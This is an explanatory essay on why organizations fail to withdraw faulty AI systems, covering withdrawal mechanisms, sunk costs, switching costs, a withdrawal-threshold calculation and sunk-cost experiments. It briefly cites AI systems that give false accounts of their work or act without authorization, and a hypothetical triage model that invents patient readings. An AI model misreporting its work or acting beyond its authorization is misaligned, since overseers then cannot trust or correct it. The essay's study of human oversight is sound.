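# Escalation of commitment and the practical ability to withdraw a misbehaving AI system

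## What it means to withdraw an AI system, and who can do it

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to screen job applicants, answer customers, write software and advise on medical care. Sometimes such a system misbehaves, meaning it does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted and that causes or risks harm. For example, it may give false accounts of its own work, act without authorization or make biased decisions. The organization can then withdraw the system, which means taking it, or one version of it, fully or partly out of use, either temporarily or permanently.

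An organization that is able to withdraw an AI system may still not do so. People sometimes persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which researchers call escalation of commitment. An organization may also keep a faulty system for the sound reason that stopping it would do more damage than the fault does. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an off switch helps only if people spot the danger in time, can trace it to components they can reach, and can interrupt those components without creating a worse hazard. An organization may have the legal authority and physical access to withdraw a system and still be unable to stop using it, because it has no other way of doing the work. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements.

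ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of them. It found that 12% said their organization has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. In an earlier release of the results, *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 32% believed they could do it within an hour. Respondents gave these answers from belief rather than from timed drills, and one who does not know the answer may have a colleague who does. Still, few of these organizations seem to have practised halting an AI system.

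### Forms of withdrawal

In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department uses triage software. A nurse types in a patient's complaint and measurements, and the software proposes how urgently a doctor should see the patient and gives a written reason. A medical-software firm sells the product, but the language model inside it belongs to another company, the developer, which runs the model on its own computers and charges the firm for each request. After a routine update of the model, a nurse notices that some of the reasons cite a normal blood pressure that nobody measured.

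The mildest response is to limit a feature. The hospital could keep the software's summaries of patients' notes and turn off the urgency scores. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists many such limits that a developer can impose, including filters on outputs, caps on the number of requests, a block on browsing the web or calling other software, and a ban on high-stakes uses. These limits work only if somebody built the product in separable parts and gave a responsible person access to the settings. If the score and the summary arrive together in one reply that the hospital cannot alter, it can only switch off both.

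Suspension stops the whole system for a time while people examine a suspected fault. Someone must be able to revoke access at once, and there must be a fallback, which can be people, older software or a second supplier, to do the work in the meantime. In triage, the fallback is a nurse with a printed scale. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Covid-19 trials that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused when participants fell ill, whether or not the product was the cause. Restarting also needs preparation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

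A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. It helps only if the developer still runs the earlier version, the firm's software still works with it, and it does not have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing previous versions too when nobody knows whether going back would help. Providers also retire old versions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls on models in use, describes how OpenAI announces retirements in advance by email and on a public page, while Amazon's and Google's cloud services follow their ordinary procedures for ending a product. A hospital that plans to return to last spring's version needs to know when the developer will switch it off.

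Removing a system from sale, which ends its supply, is roughly what the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, calls "withdrawal". Under *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, a withdrawal is a measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a "recall" is a measure to have a system returned, taken out of service or disabled when organizations already have it. After a legal withdrawal, no new hospital could buy the triage software, but the emergency department could go on using it. The distinction matters less in practice when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can cut off new and existing customers by closing the same access point. In either case, the supplier needs a current list of who depends on the product. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first, and note that people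 who use a model through another firm's product are harder to identify than direct customers.

Decommissioning is the planned, permanent removal of a system, its data, its connections and the duties attached to it. It requires an inventory of all these and a named person to deal with what remains. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that what remains includes altered routines, lost skills, records that contain the system's past judgements, and harm for which nobody has answered. The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag claims for childcare benefit as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that it had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and in 2021, after the algorithm was gone, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received redress. The evidence is thinner for Frimpong's other case, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because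 it marked down women. Frimpong concedes that no public record documents any lasting effect on how Amazon hires.

Most of these preparations cost money before anything has gone wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends them anyway in *Manage*, part of the guidance it publishes with its AI risk framework. *Manage* recommends backup systems, thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, assigned responsibility, and contingency plans for AI from another company. NIST is now revising the framework.

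### The chain from developer to regulator

The hospital is called the deploying organization in this field, meaning the body that uses an AI system in its own work. It can act quickly, for example by telling the nurses to ignore the scores that same day, but it cannot change the version of the model or see whether other hospitals have encountered the same fault.

The software firm is a reseller that builds the model into its own product. It can turn off the scores for every customer at once, ask the developer for the earlier version, or switch to another company's model if its engineers have prepared for that. The developer controls the model's versions, so it can roll the model back for everybody, restrict one customer's account, or shut the model down. It sees requests and replies but seldom learns what happened to the patient. *Beyond Training* describes Anthropic's usage policy as setting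 out steps from slowing a customer's access to suspending it and then ending it. Those steps are for customers who break the rules, but in the hospital's case the customer is in good standing and the model is faulty.

A regulator or a court can order any of these parties to act, but usually has to hear about the problem from one of them. *Article 20*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider with reason to think that its high-risk AI system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and deploying organizations. If triage software counts as high-risk, this duty falls on the software firm in the middle of the chain, because it is the provider of the triage system, while the developer provides the model inside it.

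If everyone does their part, a withdrawal might go like this. On Monday the head nurse turns off the scores, goes back to the printed scale and reports the invented readings to the software firm. On Tuesday the firm finds similar reports from two other hospitals, disables the scores for all its customers, and tells the developer and the authority. The developer reproduces the fault, moves the firm's requests to the previous version and checks whether other products have the same fault. The firm tests the previous version on past cases before offering the scores again, and each hospital decides for itself whether to use them.

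Any handover can fail. A helpdesk may file the nurse's report as a typing mistake, or the firm may wait because its largest customer is about to renew. Decisions also come down the chain without warning. If the developer shuts down the model for a reason unrelated to medicine, the emergency department loses its triage software when every other user loses the model.

Someone in each organization must have the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write down who may order a shutdown, including when senior people are out of reach. In one of their hypothetical incidents, the leader of the overnight security team shuts the model down while the executives are asleep. They also cite Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord.

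The chain works like this only while the developer keeps the model on computers it controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone can then download a copy and run it. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall the copies, although some developers have tried to retract published weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Published weights also have an advantage for the hospital. If the software firm runs its own copy, nobody upstream can suspend the model for safety reasons, but nobody upstream can retire last spring's version either, so the firm can return to that version as long as it keeps the file.

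### Sunk costs, switching costs and dependence

Suppose the hospital has spent €2 million on installing the triage software and training staff. That money is a sunk cost because no later decision can recover it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, define the sunk cost effect as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it. They regard this as an error because a choice can affect only future costs and benefits. In their example, a man insists on going to a football game in a blizzard so as not to waste his $12 ticket, although he has lost the $12 whether or not he goes. Similarly, licence fees that the hospital must pay whether or not it uses the software should not count in favour of using it, even if the invoices have not yet arrived.

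Replacing the software would take four months and another €600,000. This is a switching cost, the future cost of moving to another system or to none, and it is a sound reason to hesitate. A penalty for ending the contract early is also a switching cost, because the hospital pays it only if it leaves.

Dependence is the degree to which the work would suffer if the system stopped. When the software arrived, the hospital cut its triage nurses from six a shift to four, and those it has hired since have never used the printed scale. If the software stopped tonight, patients would wait longer and the nurses would make mistakes. Money alone would not fix this by morning. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence on AI models to grow as more users adopt them for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before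 other businesses had come to rely on either. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many products depend on it. Two short-lived public releases are poor evidence of what a company would do with a model that thousands of firms pay for.

Escalation of commitment means continuing with a failing course of action, or adding to it, because of what has already been invested in it or who chose it. The hospital's chief information officer championed the software. If she buys an extra module to check the scores, mainly because dropping the product would look like admitting she chose badly, she is escalating. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of whether language models show the same tendency, traces the idea to research on organizations in the late 1970s and lists several proposed causes: sunk costs, feeling personally accountable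 for the first decision, and feeling that the project is nearly finished. It also treats "lock-in" as another name for similar behaviour. This obscures a useful distinction, because a customer can judge the situation correctly and still be locked in by switching costs.

Persistence alone does not prove a bias. The management scholar Barry Staw's 1997 definition, repeated in Jean-Christophe Le Coze's *Post Normal Accident* (Taylor & Francis, 2020), describes the typical escalation situation as one with past losses, a choice between persisting and withdrawing, and uncertain consequences. When the consequences are uncertain, persisting is sometimes the better choice.

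Changing one fact at a time helps to tell these motives apart. Suppose a donor had paid the €2 million. If the managers would then drop the software, the sunk cost is influencing them. Suppose instead that a rival offered a tested replacement, installed overnight for free. If the managers would still refuse to switch, switching costs cannot be the reason.

### Why a faulty system stays in use

Suppose the hospital leaves the scores on for six months after the nurse first notices the invented readings. The managers may be biased towards continuing, for the reasons just described. They may have considered the matter fairly and decided that turning the scores off would be too expensive, with four nurses a shift and no replacement ready. Or they may never have heard about the problem, because the nurse told a supervisor, the supervisor told the helpdesk, and the report stopped there. In all three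 cases, an outsider would see only that the system was still running despite a known fault.

The evidence has to distinguish between the reasons a system is not withdrawn, because each needs a different remedy. Handing the decision to a manager who did not choose the software may correct a bias, but a department whose nurses cannot triage by hand needs a fallback instead. Neither measure helps if the helpdesk does not pass reports on to someone who can act on them.

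Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. If reports are lost, the sequence stops before anyone with authority makes a decision. Bias distorts the decision, whereas the losses that withdrawal would cause are a legitimate factor in it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that automatic limits can avoid some of the delay by acting on a warning sign before people understand its cause. Reports of a problem with an AI system have to pass through an unusually long chain of organisations. Each hospital may see one odd score a month, so only the software firm could notice a pattern, and only the developer could find the same fault in other products. O'Brien and colleagues list monitoring across developers, partner companies and downstream applications as one of the hard problems of incident response.

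The explanations can also reinforce one another. A manager who defended the purchase has little reason to look for complaints, and staff who know the hospital cannot do without the software may stop complaining.

An organization can make the opposite mistake and withdraw a useful system on weak evidence. The triage software may catch heart attacks that a tired nurse would miss. If the invented readings appeared in five of ten thousand cases and never changed the urgency score, switching the software off could harm more patients than it protects. That harm would be harder to see because nobody would report what the software would have caught. O'Brien and colleagues warn that alarms with too low a threshold lead companies to pull models needlessly and teach staff to ignore the alarms. They suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. How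 much evidence should justify a full withdrawal depends on the harm of keeping the system running and the harm of switching it off. The hospital could first try turning off the score only for patients whose blood pressure nobody has entered.

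## When keeping a faulty system is rational

Withdrawing a system is the better choice only if a fault is probable enough, and a short calculation gives that threshold from the harm of keeping the system and the harm of switching it off. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to decide claims, and its staff report that the system has begun to reject valid ones. The staff may be right, or they may have misread a run of unusual claims.

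### A rule for withdrawal

Let p be the probability that the fault is real and H the loss it causes each month if it is. The system is worth b more per month than the fallback, a team of human claims handlers. Withdrawing the system has a one-time cost of S for hiring, retraining and reconnecting older software. T is the number of months the company looks ahead, perhaps until it would have replaced the system anyway.

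If the company keeps the system, it expects to lose p × H × T. If it withdraws the system, it gives up b × T and pays S. Withdrawal is cheaper when p × H × T is greater than b × T + S. Dividing both sides by H × T gives the rule:

Withdraw if p > (b + S/T) / H

The money the company has already spent on the system, K, is a sunk cost and does not appear.

If the monthly loss H is $10 million, the monthly benefit b is $1 million, the switching cost S is $6 million and the horizon T is 12 months, the threshold is (1 + 0.5) / 10, or 15%. At a probability of 20%, the company should withdraw the system even though the staff are probably wrong about the fault, rather than wait until the fault is more likely than not.

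Now suppose the company has let most of its handlers go and rebuilt its other software around the system, so that S is $60 million. The threshold rises to 60%. If the remaining handlers are also out of practice, the system's advantage over them grows to $3 million a month and the threshold reaches 80%. The advantage has grown only because the alternative has become worse.

If a manager at the company that can leave for $6 million wrongly counts the $40 million already spent as a cost of stopping, the manager will put that cost at $46 million and arrive at a threshold of 48%.

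| Situation | Monthly benefit (b) | Cost of stopping used in the decision | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap exit | $1m | $6m | 15% |
| Cheap exit, but the manager adds past spending | $1m | $46m | 48% |
| High switching cost | $1m | $60m | 60% |
| High switching cost and a decayed fallback | $3m | $60m | 80% |

Bias and dependence therefore look alike from outside. An unbiased company with a true switching cost of $46 million would also have a threshold of 48%. If the probability of a fault is 40%, both companies keep their systems. The unbiased company is right to do so, because withdrawal would cost it $58 million and avoid an expected loss of only $48 million. The biased manager gives up an expected saving of $30 million. To tell the two apart, a regulator would have to check each company's estimate of S for money already spent.

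The rule is easy to manipulate through the choice of T, the time horizon. With three months left before a planned replacement, the threshold for the company with cheap exit doubles to 30%. The higher threshold is sometimes correct, but a manager who wants to keep a system can also choose a short horizon to justify doing so.

H is a harder problem because the company may not bear all of the loss. Suppose half of the $10 million falls on customers who never appeal, and the company ignores it. Its threshold for withdrawal is then 30% when exit is cheap. With a switching cost of $60 million and a benefit of $1 million, the threshold is 120%, so the company would keep the system even if it were certain of the fault. "Rational" here means only that the decision suits the company's own accounts.

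The rule also assumes that withdrawal ends the loss and that the loss is steady. Some faults do little harm in most months but could cause a disaster in one. If the average monthly loss were $100 million, even the most dependent company in the table would have a threshold of only 8%. But nobody can estimate such an average well from a few months without a disaster.

### What cheap exit is worth

Before anything goes wrong, the company can also ask what the ability to stop is worth. Economists call this ability an abandonment option. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of appearing at the start of next year, and the company will be certain of it if it appears.

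Keeping the faulty system for 12 months would cost $120 million. If exit is cheap, leaving costs $18 million ($12 million in lost benefit plus $6 million to switch), so the option is worth 0.1 × (120 − 18), or $10.2 million. For the company with a high switching cost and a decayed fallback, leaving costs $96 million, so the option is worth 0.1 × (120 − 96), or $2.4 million.

For that year, the company could reasonably spend up to the $7.8 million difference on keeping exit cheap, whether by keeping handlers in practice, maintaining the old software or paying a second supplier. However, the spending would appear in every budget, while the benefit would appear in only one year in ten.

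These values assume that the company would use the option. If its managers would act on a known fault only half the time, the option with cheap exit is worth $5.1 million instead of $10.2 million, and keeping exit cheap is worth $3.9 million instead of $7.8 million. A fallback that costs $5 million a year would then no longer be worth buying.

Companies often give up the ability to withdraw a system cheaply as soon as they adopt it. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive the conditions under which replacing an employee with AI minimizes an organization's costs, after allowing for risks such as unreliability and regulatory breaches. In their model, adoption can change a workforce abruptly. This could remove all at once the staff a company would fall back on if it withdrew the AI, so a company that compares the cost of staff with the cost of AI should count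 the loss of that fallback as a cost of AI.

### Waiting for better evidence

Suppose that instead of deciding now on the evidence it has, the company could investigate for a month and learn whether the fault is real. It has cheap exit and puts the probability of a fault at 20%. Withdrawing the system today saves an average of $6 million compared with keeping it all year. Waiting a month and withdrawing only if the fault is real saves $93 million one time in five, or $18.6 million on average. Waiting is better even though 20% is above the 15% threshold for withdrawal, and it remains better until the probability reaches about 67%.

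Suspending the system for the month is better still. Suppose this costs $0.5 million in overtime and $1 million in lost benefit. It avoids an expected $2 million of harm, so the average saving rises to $19.1 million. For that month, the company should suspend the system if p is above (1 + 0.5) / 10, which is again 15%.

A company that suspends its system for a month does not pay the $60 million switching cost, because it has not yet replaced anything. A company that needs 60% certainty to withdraw its system needs only 15% to suspend it. If the fallback has decayed and b is $3 million, the threshold is 35% for suspension and 80% for withdrawal. Suspension postpones the cost of replacing the system, but customers still get worse work from the fallback in the meantime. If no handlers are left, the company cannot suspend the system for $0.5 million.

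The economist Avinash Dixit made the general case for delay. In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), he observed that firms absorb operating losses for long periods and can stay in a market even after prices fall well below average variable cost. His model in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) offers an explanation. A firm pays to enter a market where the price moves unpredictably, and it would have to pay again if it left and came back, so it tolerates losses for a while in case the price recovers. Economists use "hysteresis" for the resulting gap between the price at which a firm enters and the lower price at which it leaves.

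According to *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a theoretical paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the range of conditions in which a firm neither enters nor leaves tends to widen as sunk costs grow. The entry cost delays exit because the firm might have to pay it again to return, so the reason to wait is a possible future cost, not past spending. An insurer that would need new approval from a regulator to restart its system has this reason to wait, but one that can restart it by changing a setting does not.

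The comparison with prices is imperfect because a price can recover by itself, whereas a fault in an AI model usually stays until somebody repairs it. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* also finds that more persistent shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave, so even under this theory a lasting fault is a poor reason to wait. Uncertainty does not always favour delay. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a research project with unpredictable outcomes and found that a firm may do best to abandon it quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

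Elfenbein and Knott (2015), in *Time to exit*, tested several explanations of why firms delay exit, using the whole population of US banks between 1984 and 1997. The banks' behaviour was consistent with the rational explanation that owners wait because they are unsure how able their bank is, but not with another rational explanation, that firms stay to avoid the cost of re-entry. After allowing for owners' uncertainty, Elfenbein and Knott still found that banks were biased, giving bad news about profits less weight than good news. An abstract of an earlier version, which the blog Organizations and Markets posted in *More on ACAC* (2011), attributes most of the delay beyond rational benchmarks to efforts to avoid a mistaken exit.

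A bank unsure of its own ability and an insurer unsure whether a fault is real are more like each other than like a firm waiting for a price to rise. Waiting helps the insurer only if new evidence will arrive. If nobody is investigating, the insurer loses an expected $2 million a month to the possible fault and gains $1 million from the system. Anyone who decides to wait should therefore assign an investigator and set an end date.

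### When past spending is a clue

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people often have good reason to let sunk costs influence their decisions, because past spending carries information, affects their reputation or leaves them short of money and time.

Their argument is compatible with the rule, because in each case past spending changes one of the other quantities. Suppose $15 million of the insurer's $40 million paid for a long trial in which human handlers decided the same claims as the system and found no wrongful rejections. That record is a reason to assign a lower p to a vague complaint. Spending the $15 million on licences would have provided no such evidence. The trial also becomes much weaker evidence once the developer has updated the model.

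Reputation belongs in S, because withdrawing may lead suppliers to see the insurer as a customer that leaves at the first complaint and to offer it worse terms next time. An insurer that has spent its budget may also be unable to find $60 million for a replacement, however strongly the rule favours one. It is constrained by the amount left in its account. When a manager cites the $40 million as a reason to continue, a colleague can fairly ask which of p, H, b, S or T it changes. If the manager has no answer, citing the $40 million probably reflects bias.

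*Mnemonomics* (2011) presents a theory in which people with limited memory use what they have spent on a project as a clue to why they started it. A manager who inherits the claims system might infer from its price that someone once had good reasons to buy it. The inference is reasonable, but those reasons predate the fault. An organization can avoid this guesswork by recording why it bought a system and what would lead it to reconsider.

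Spending can also make a project cheaper to finish. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, writes of "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs. For example, a company should not start a project that costs $40 million and will return $30 million. Once it has spent $25 million, however, the remaining $15 million buys a return of $30 million, so it should finish. This reasoning depends on an accurate estimate of the remaining cost. If the project team reports at every review that it needs another $15 million, the project can pass each review on its merits and still lose a great deal of money. A company that keeps paying for one more repair to a faulty AI system is in the same position.

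Persistence may also be rational when people cannot rank their options. Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, in work summarized by the business school IESE, suggest that preferences are sometimes incomplete in this way, and that staying with an earlier choice then keeps a person's decisions consistent. This could justify keeping a supplier when its strengths are hard to compare with a rival's. It gives little support to an insurer that keeps a faulty system after working out that withdrawal is cheaper.

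### Managers who protect their reputation

The calculation has treated the insurer as a single decision-maker, but the decision is made by a particular manager, whose interests can differ from the company's. Suppose the manager's bonus reflects 1% of the company's gains and losses, and admitting that the system has failed would cost the manager $200,000 in future pay. Leaving a real fault running for a year would cost the manager $1.2 million in bonus. Withdrawing the system would cost $180,000 in bonus plus the $200,000 in future pay. The manager will therefore withdraw it only if p is above about 32%, although withdrawal benefits the company once p is above 15%.

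The system stays on when it should not, even though this manager reasons correctly and ignores past spending, and the company does not depend heavily on the system. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut formalized this argument in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989). In their model, a manager has private information, and dropping a project would reveal that the manager had chosen badly. Because this would lower the manager's standing, persisting can be the manager's best choice. An observer might mistake this persistence for the sunk cost effect.

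The type of evidence managers receive also matters. Halac and Kremer (2020), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, model a manager who learns privately about a project and may delay quitting to protect their reputation. Their main example is banking, where managers can roll over bad loans instead of admitting a loss. A loan seems sound until the borrower defaults, so managers learn from bad news. In this setting, the distortion tends to be greater when people expect the project to be good. An earlier draft, Halac and Kremer (2016), cites evidence from Rajan (1994) that banks roll over bad debt in good times, when admitting to it harms a bank's reputation more. The draft adds that problem loans are rarer in good times, which makes the overall pattern hard to predict.

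A deployed AI system often resembles a loan in this respect, because it seems to work until somebody notices an incident. If the result carries over to AI, managers have the most to lose from reporting the first serious fault in a widely admired system. The work described here includes no test of this on AI systems.

Concern for reputation does not have to cause delay. In *Career Concerns and Policy Intransigence*, Thomas studies a decision-maker who cares about both social welfare and public opinion of her ability. Thomas shows that she can stop at the efficient time under many assumptions about what she learns, even though persisting would suggest that she has seen good news. Outcomes in these models depend on who knows what, so the models cannot establish how common reputational delay is. The bank data offer some support for it, since Elfenbein and Knott found longer delays where ownership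 and control were further apart.

One remedy is to give managers a larger share of the company's gains and losses, so that reputation matters less. In the example, a manager whose bonus reflected 10% of those gains and losses would have a threshold of about 17%. But a larger share may create its own bias. In an experiment in *Equity stakes and exit*, participants with strong financial incentives remained too optimistic and left late, while those without them left at nearly the best time.

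### Why organizations leave the option unused

An organization can have an easy exit, good evidence and honest managers and still fail to stop. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, explain why this happens to exploratory business projects. They accept the logic of real options theory, which treats an early investment like a financial option. The firm pays a little now for the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. But they argue that the value comes from being able to abandon the project, and that firms count this value in advance without making sure they will abandon anything.

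The holder of a financial option can watch its market price, cannot improve the underlying asset, and faces an expiry date. A project team has no market price to watch, usually has no deadline, and can always try something else. If a technology misses its targets, more time or money might still bring success, and if customers reject a product, other customers might want it. A team can prove that a project works by making it work once, but no number of setbacks proves that it never will. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure".

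People at different levels of a firm also see the decision differently. Senior executives hold many options and can let one go, but the managers of a single project, in Adner and Levinthal's phrase, are the option. These managers know less about the alternatives, and their careers suffer if the project ends. Their dedication makes them likely to succeed but bad at stopping. At one high-technology firm, managers told Adner and Levinthal of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

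Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing the limits of a project at the start, with milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow choice of markets. They admit that a firm that stops on schedule may throw away an unexpected discovery. They also argue that firms that actually use real options can be recognized because they should abandon projects earlier and more often than others.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that this argument overemphasizes abandonment. A firm can also shrink a project, redirect it or design it for several uses. Criteria fixed at the start reflect what managers knew then, and part of a project's purpose is to learn more. They blame well-known corporate failures on poor project management rather than on the theory, and they list other conditions that help firms stop projects, such as replacing a project's champion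 or having people who didn't start the project evaluate it.

McGrath and colleagues give the example of a team planning products for Bluetooth, the short-range wireless technology. The team first proposed a large, irreversible investment. After McGrath advised the team, it began with small markets and staged the spending. The company later closed the venture as a separate business and moved it into an existing unit. McGrath and colleagues say the lower sunk costs made this change easier. This is a single case reported by the adviser, but it is consistent with the value of cheap exit calculated above.

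Two other replies are more optimistic about organizations. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, suggest that organizations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, because organizations that ignore optionlike investments suffer for it. Such rules develop only with time and repeated failures, and many organizations have used AI only briefly and seen few failures. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that escalation arises mainly in organizations that are regulated or not run for profit. Even if that is correct, it offers no reassurance about hospitals, tax offices and insurers, which are among the organizations whose AI systems can do the most harm.

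Venture capital challenges this optimism, because its investors make such decisions professionally and for profit. McGrath later described a 2007 study by Isin Guler suggesting that office politics, reluctance to admit defeat and sunk costs all influence these investors. She called the findings "sobering" for people who, like her, had recommended shutting down failing projects ruthlessly, and wondered whether ordinary companies would do much worse.

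Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics treat a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. Their reply is reasonable for exploratory projects, because better management does not remove the choice between stopping on time and staying open to surprises.

For an AI system already in use, the trade-off is milder. The insurer's staff can show that the system rejected a valid claim, which is much easier than showing that a new technology will never work. They cannot prove that the next update will fail to fix the problem, and a supplier can keep promising a fix indefinitely. But the insurer loses little permanently by suspending the system, because it can switch the system on again if the update works. The insurer can therefore set a strict rule for suspension in advance, such as stopping the system when a check of 200 rejected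 claims finds more than ten that were valid, and decide on permanent removal later, when it knows more.

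## Experiments and field data on sunk costs

An insurer with a strict rule for suspending its claims system still needs managers who will follow it regardless of the $40 million they have already spent. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can ignore past spending, mostly by giving students invented business problems. In these problems, the researcher decides who made the earlier choice, what it cost and how it turned out, which makes it easier to separate bias from the costs of stopping.

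### Staw's investment task

Barry Staw started this line of research with an experiment published in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Many of the roughly 240 business students who took part played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. In the scenario, set in 1967, the company had $10 million in research money for one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The students studied ten years of financial results, chose a division and briefly justified their choice. Staw also had them write their names on every page to make them feel responsible.

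The story then moved to 1972. Some students learned that their chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and the rest learned the opposite. All of them then divided $20 million between the two divisions as they liked. Another group of students read that a previous executive had made the first decision, saw the same good or bad results, and divided the same $20 million.

Students who had chosen a division themselves and then seen it fail gave it about $13 million on average. In each of the other three groups, the division that had received the first investment got between $8 million and $10 million.

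A failing division may be the one that needs money most, so funding it is not necessarily a mistake. The evidence of bias is the gap in funding between two groups that saw the same bad results and differed only in who had made the first choice. Staw attributed this gap to self-justification, in which people invest more to show themselves and others that their first decision was sound. Both groups knew the company had already spent $10 million, so the experiment tests the effect of responsibility and cannot isolate the effect of sunk costs.

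### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer instead varied the price people paid. At their request, the ticket seller at Ohio University's theatre sold season tickets for the normal $15, for $13 or for $8, in random order. They excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples, which left 54. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

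This is one of the few early tests with real purchases, but its evidence is weak. The overall analysis found no significant effect of price. The difference in the first half was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is odd if the amount spent drives people to the theatre.

The aircraft problem produced a much larger difference. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling its own radar-invisible plane, which was faster and far cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money to finish. A second group considered spending $1 million on the same inferior plane with nothing yet invested, and only 10 of 60 agreed.

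The second group might have refused because a $1 million plane sounded shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer raised the price to $10 million for a third group. Again, 10 of 60 agreed.

Another of their problems is closer to the choice between an AI system and its replacement. The owner of a printing company can buy a bankrupt rival's press for $10,000. It works 50% faster than the owner's current press at about half the cost. 77% of students would buy it if the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 53% would if the owner had just spent that money on a new press. Some who refused said they already had a good, new, expensive press. A hospital that installed triage software last month might reject a better product for the same reason.

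Training in economics did not reduce the sunk cost effect in a study by Arkes and Blumer. They asked students to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more, when both were already paid for and fell on the same weekend. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics, and even when their own economics professor handed out the question.

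However, the ski problem has a flaw. When students had won the trips as prizes, and so had paid nothing, about half still chose the $100 trip, nearly the same share as in an earlier group that had paid for both. Arkes and Blumer had expected the effect to weaken when students had not spent their own money, but they drew no firm conclusion because questionnaires can hardly create personal involvement. Despite the instructions, many students may have assumed that the more expensive trip was better.

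### Why people carry on

Self-justification predicts that people will persist mainly with their own choices. To test this, Arkes and Blumer rewrote the aircraft problem so that students judged a company called Acme instead of running it. The share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. Responsibility seems to increase persistence, but most students wanted to finish a bad project even when they had no part in it. When Acme had spent nothing, only 2 of 37 would have started the project.

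Arkes and Blumer favor the explanation that people don't want to appear wasteful. Stopping means admitting that the earlier money was wasted, and spending more postpones the admission. This explanation fits the printing press case, where nothing had failed and nobody had a bad decision to defend. Appealing to waste can also persuade others. Two US senators defended an expensive canal in 1981 by saying that ending it would waste what taxpayers had already paid. Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before opponents noticed, expecting that nobody would stop once so much steel and concrete was in the ground. A software supplier could use the same tactic by getting a customer to pay for expensive integration early.

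Loss framing is a different explanation that does not depend on embarrassment. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, losing a first $1 million causes 1 unit of pain, but going from a $9 million loss to a $10 million loss adds only 0.16 units.

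Suppose a manager has lost $9 million on a project and can spend another $1 million on a last attempt, which has a 6% chance of returning $10 million and recovering everything spent. On average, the attempt loses $400,000. If pain is the square root of the total loss in millions, stopping causes a pain of √9, or 3, while continuing causes an expected pain of 94% of √10, or 2.97. Continuing therefore feels slightly better, though a manager with no past loss would refuse the same bet. Prospect theory also holds that people give extra weight to losses that are certain, which makes stopping look even worse.

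The third explanation is closeness to completion. In the aircraft problem, the company had spent 90% of the budget and finished 90% of the work, so either could have made students continue. Conlon and Garland varied the two separately in experiments published in 1993 and found that closeness to completion mattered much more than the money spent. For an AI system in use, closeness to completion matters mainly during repairs, when a team that believes it has almost fixed a fault has a reason to ask for another month.

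Past spending may also change what people believe. Students in another version of the aircraft problem estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those who had already invested and 34% among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism caused the decision to continue or followed from it. This seven-point difference is too small to explain a fall from 85% to 17% in the share willing to spend, but it matters for the threshold rule because a manager who leaves the $40 million out of the calculation may still let it lower their estimate of the probability that the fault is real.

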